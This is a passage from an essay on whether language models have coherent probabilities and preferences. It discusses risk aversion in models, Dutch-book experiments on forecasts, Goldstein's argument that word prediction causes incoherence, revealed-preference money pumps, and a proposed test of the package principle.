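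The newest models don't always choose by expected value either. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average when it was $10 and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 would give up nothing at $10 and about 8% at $10 million. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

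Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem applies to the first two. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion that gave up 5% of the $10 gamble would give up about 48% of a $1,000 one, a far larger share than either model gave up even at $10 million. So if these models have stable preferences of this kind and judge each choice separately, some pair of independent choices would lead them to a dominated combination. The experiment didn't include a search for such a pair, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a model would meet one.

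### Probabilities that a bettor could exploit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) provide the best evidence about Dutch books. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next day, such as the return falling within a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at prices equal to the model's probabilities.

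In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges, and 0.8167 to the range that covered both. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy tickets on the two narrow ranges, sell one on the wide range, and make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did. The horse agent made the same mistake in the other direction.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Earlier work, such as *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), had used similar imaginary bets to check forecasts against particular rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar's method checks them against everything the rules of probability imply for a given set of events.

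The profit a bettor could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B depended on how the model was questioned. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, could raise this profit about tenfold. Asking about an event and its opposite together lowered it. Asking about all 14 events together reduced it almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what was left.

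GPT-OSS-120B gave different probabilities when it saw all the questions together, and a bettor could not exploit them. This looks like the human result, where people chose well once they saw the combination. Schick's agent, however, keeps its incoherent credences and refuses the bundle. Andrews and Sarkar never offered the models any bets, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model with incoherent probabilities would have accepted a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. They also tried the joint questions on only one model and one kind of forecast.

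The usual method of asking one question per session imitates how separate users ask a model for forecasts. A model with no record of the other sessions can't price the portfolio as a whole, so layer pricing wouldn't protect it.

### Does predicting words make a model incoherent?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that separate questions are bound to expose language models to Dutch books. A language model calculates how likely each word is to come next. Suppose someone asks it for the probabilities of A, B and "A or B", where A and B can't both be true, and its word probabilities reflect three hypotheses about the right answers.

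| Weight on the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will give 30% for A and 40% for B, because the first hypothesis has the most weight. But it will give 30% for "A or B", because two other hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 both imply that figure. At those prices, it would buy a $100 ticket on A and another on B for $70 in total and sell one on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happened. A person with the same uncertainty could average the hypotheses and get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent.

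The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a combined weight of 0.6. This is majority voting again, and it is close to what Chawla and colleagues think they have found.

The argument identifies one way incoherence can arise, but it need not affect every model. It requires the most likely hypothesis to have a weight below one half. Training could also teach a model to calculate the average and report it, which would make the coherent answer the most likely one. Goldstein replies that training to predict text pushes models to stay uncertain. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same question five times, 95% of its answers were identical each time. Its answers were still slightly incoherent, but a wide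 spread of competing answers is unlikely to be the main reason.

Goldstein also accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within a single conversation. After giving 30% for A and 40% for B, it can use those answers to give 70% for "A or B". He compares this to resolute choice, because the model's earlier answers constrain its later ones.

### Losing money for other reasons

When an AI agent buys or trades for someone, its record of purchases may contain a money pump even if its preferences are coherent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) shows how to measure one. Suppose a shopper buys the following.

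| | Price of apples | Price of pears | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 |

The shopper could have bought the same fruit for $4 a week by swapping the two purchases. A trader who knew the pattern could sell the shopper each week's choice, buy the other combination at market prices, and make $2 over the two weeks with no fruit left over.

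Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader could extract in this way equals the least the shopper must have wasted, whatever well-behaved utility function we attribute to them. They also show that a shopper with good preferences could leave such a record by misperceiving prices, for instance by relying on last week's prices. An AI agent working from an outdated web page might do the same. Better information would fix the problem, and the record wouldn't be evidence against the agent's preferences.

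The way options are presented can also cause losses. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (May 2025), models played a game in which they chose between baskets of prizes and could spend points to reveal what each basket contained. A model without circular preferences can still lose points in this game by spending them on information it doesn't need or by following a nudge towards a worse basket. Deception is a separate cause, and Bales points out that sellers who can lie have little need for a money pump.

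To attribute a loss to the structure of an agent's preferences, a researcher would therefore have to give the agent correct prices and honest odds, tell it about every offer in advance, and check that it still paid when the offers were reworded.

### A direct test of the package principle

None of these studies offers a model the same bets both separately and as a bundle. A direct test could use the traveller who has $4, needs $2 for the bus, and can take two $2 bets. The model would manage the traveller's money under four conditions:

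1. It sees each bet in a new conversation, with no mention of the other.
2. It sees both bets in one conversation and learns that both decisions will count.
3. It sees the bets one after the other, with a record of what the traveller already holds.
4. It sees the pair as a single offer, with the combined results worked out.

A model that accepted each bet in the first condition and refused the pair in the fourth would violate the package principle, as the traveller does. The second and third conditions would test whether the model could protect the traveller without help. If it took both bets in those conditions, it would be bracketing narrowly, like most of Tversky and Kahneman's students. The researcher should also ask the model to calculate the combined results, because a wrong answer would mean the fault was in its arithmetic.

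The traveller's bus fare makes this a better test than the original problem because it makes the total matter. In the original, a model that only calculates expected money would avoid A and D without considering the two decisions together. The original may also have been in the model's training data.

But an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the traveller's pair too, so the test couldn't show whether a model can safely have incoherent credences. To test that, the researcher could ask the model, in separate conversations, for its probabilities that Stewball will win, that Molly will win, and that one of them will. If the answers broke the addition rule, the researcher would then offer all three tickets together at the model's own prices, each improved slightly in its favour. The improvements would have to total less than the gap between the model's price for the ticket on either horse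 winning and the sum of its other two prices. A model that accepted all three bets would then lose money for certain. One that declined and changed its probabilities would have corrected the fault that the Dutch book is supposed to reveal. One that declined but still gave the same three probabilities would have avoided the loss without becoming coherent, as Schick said an agent could.
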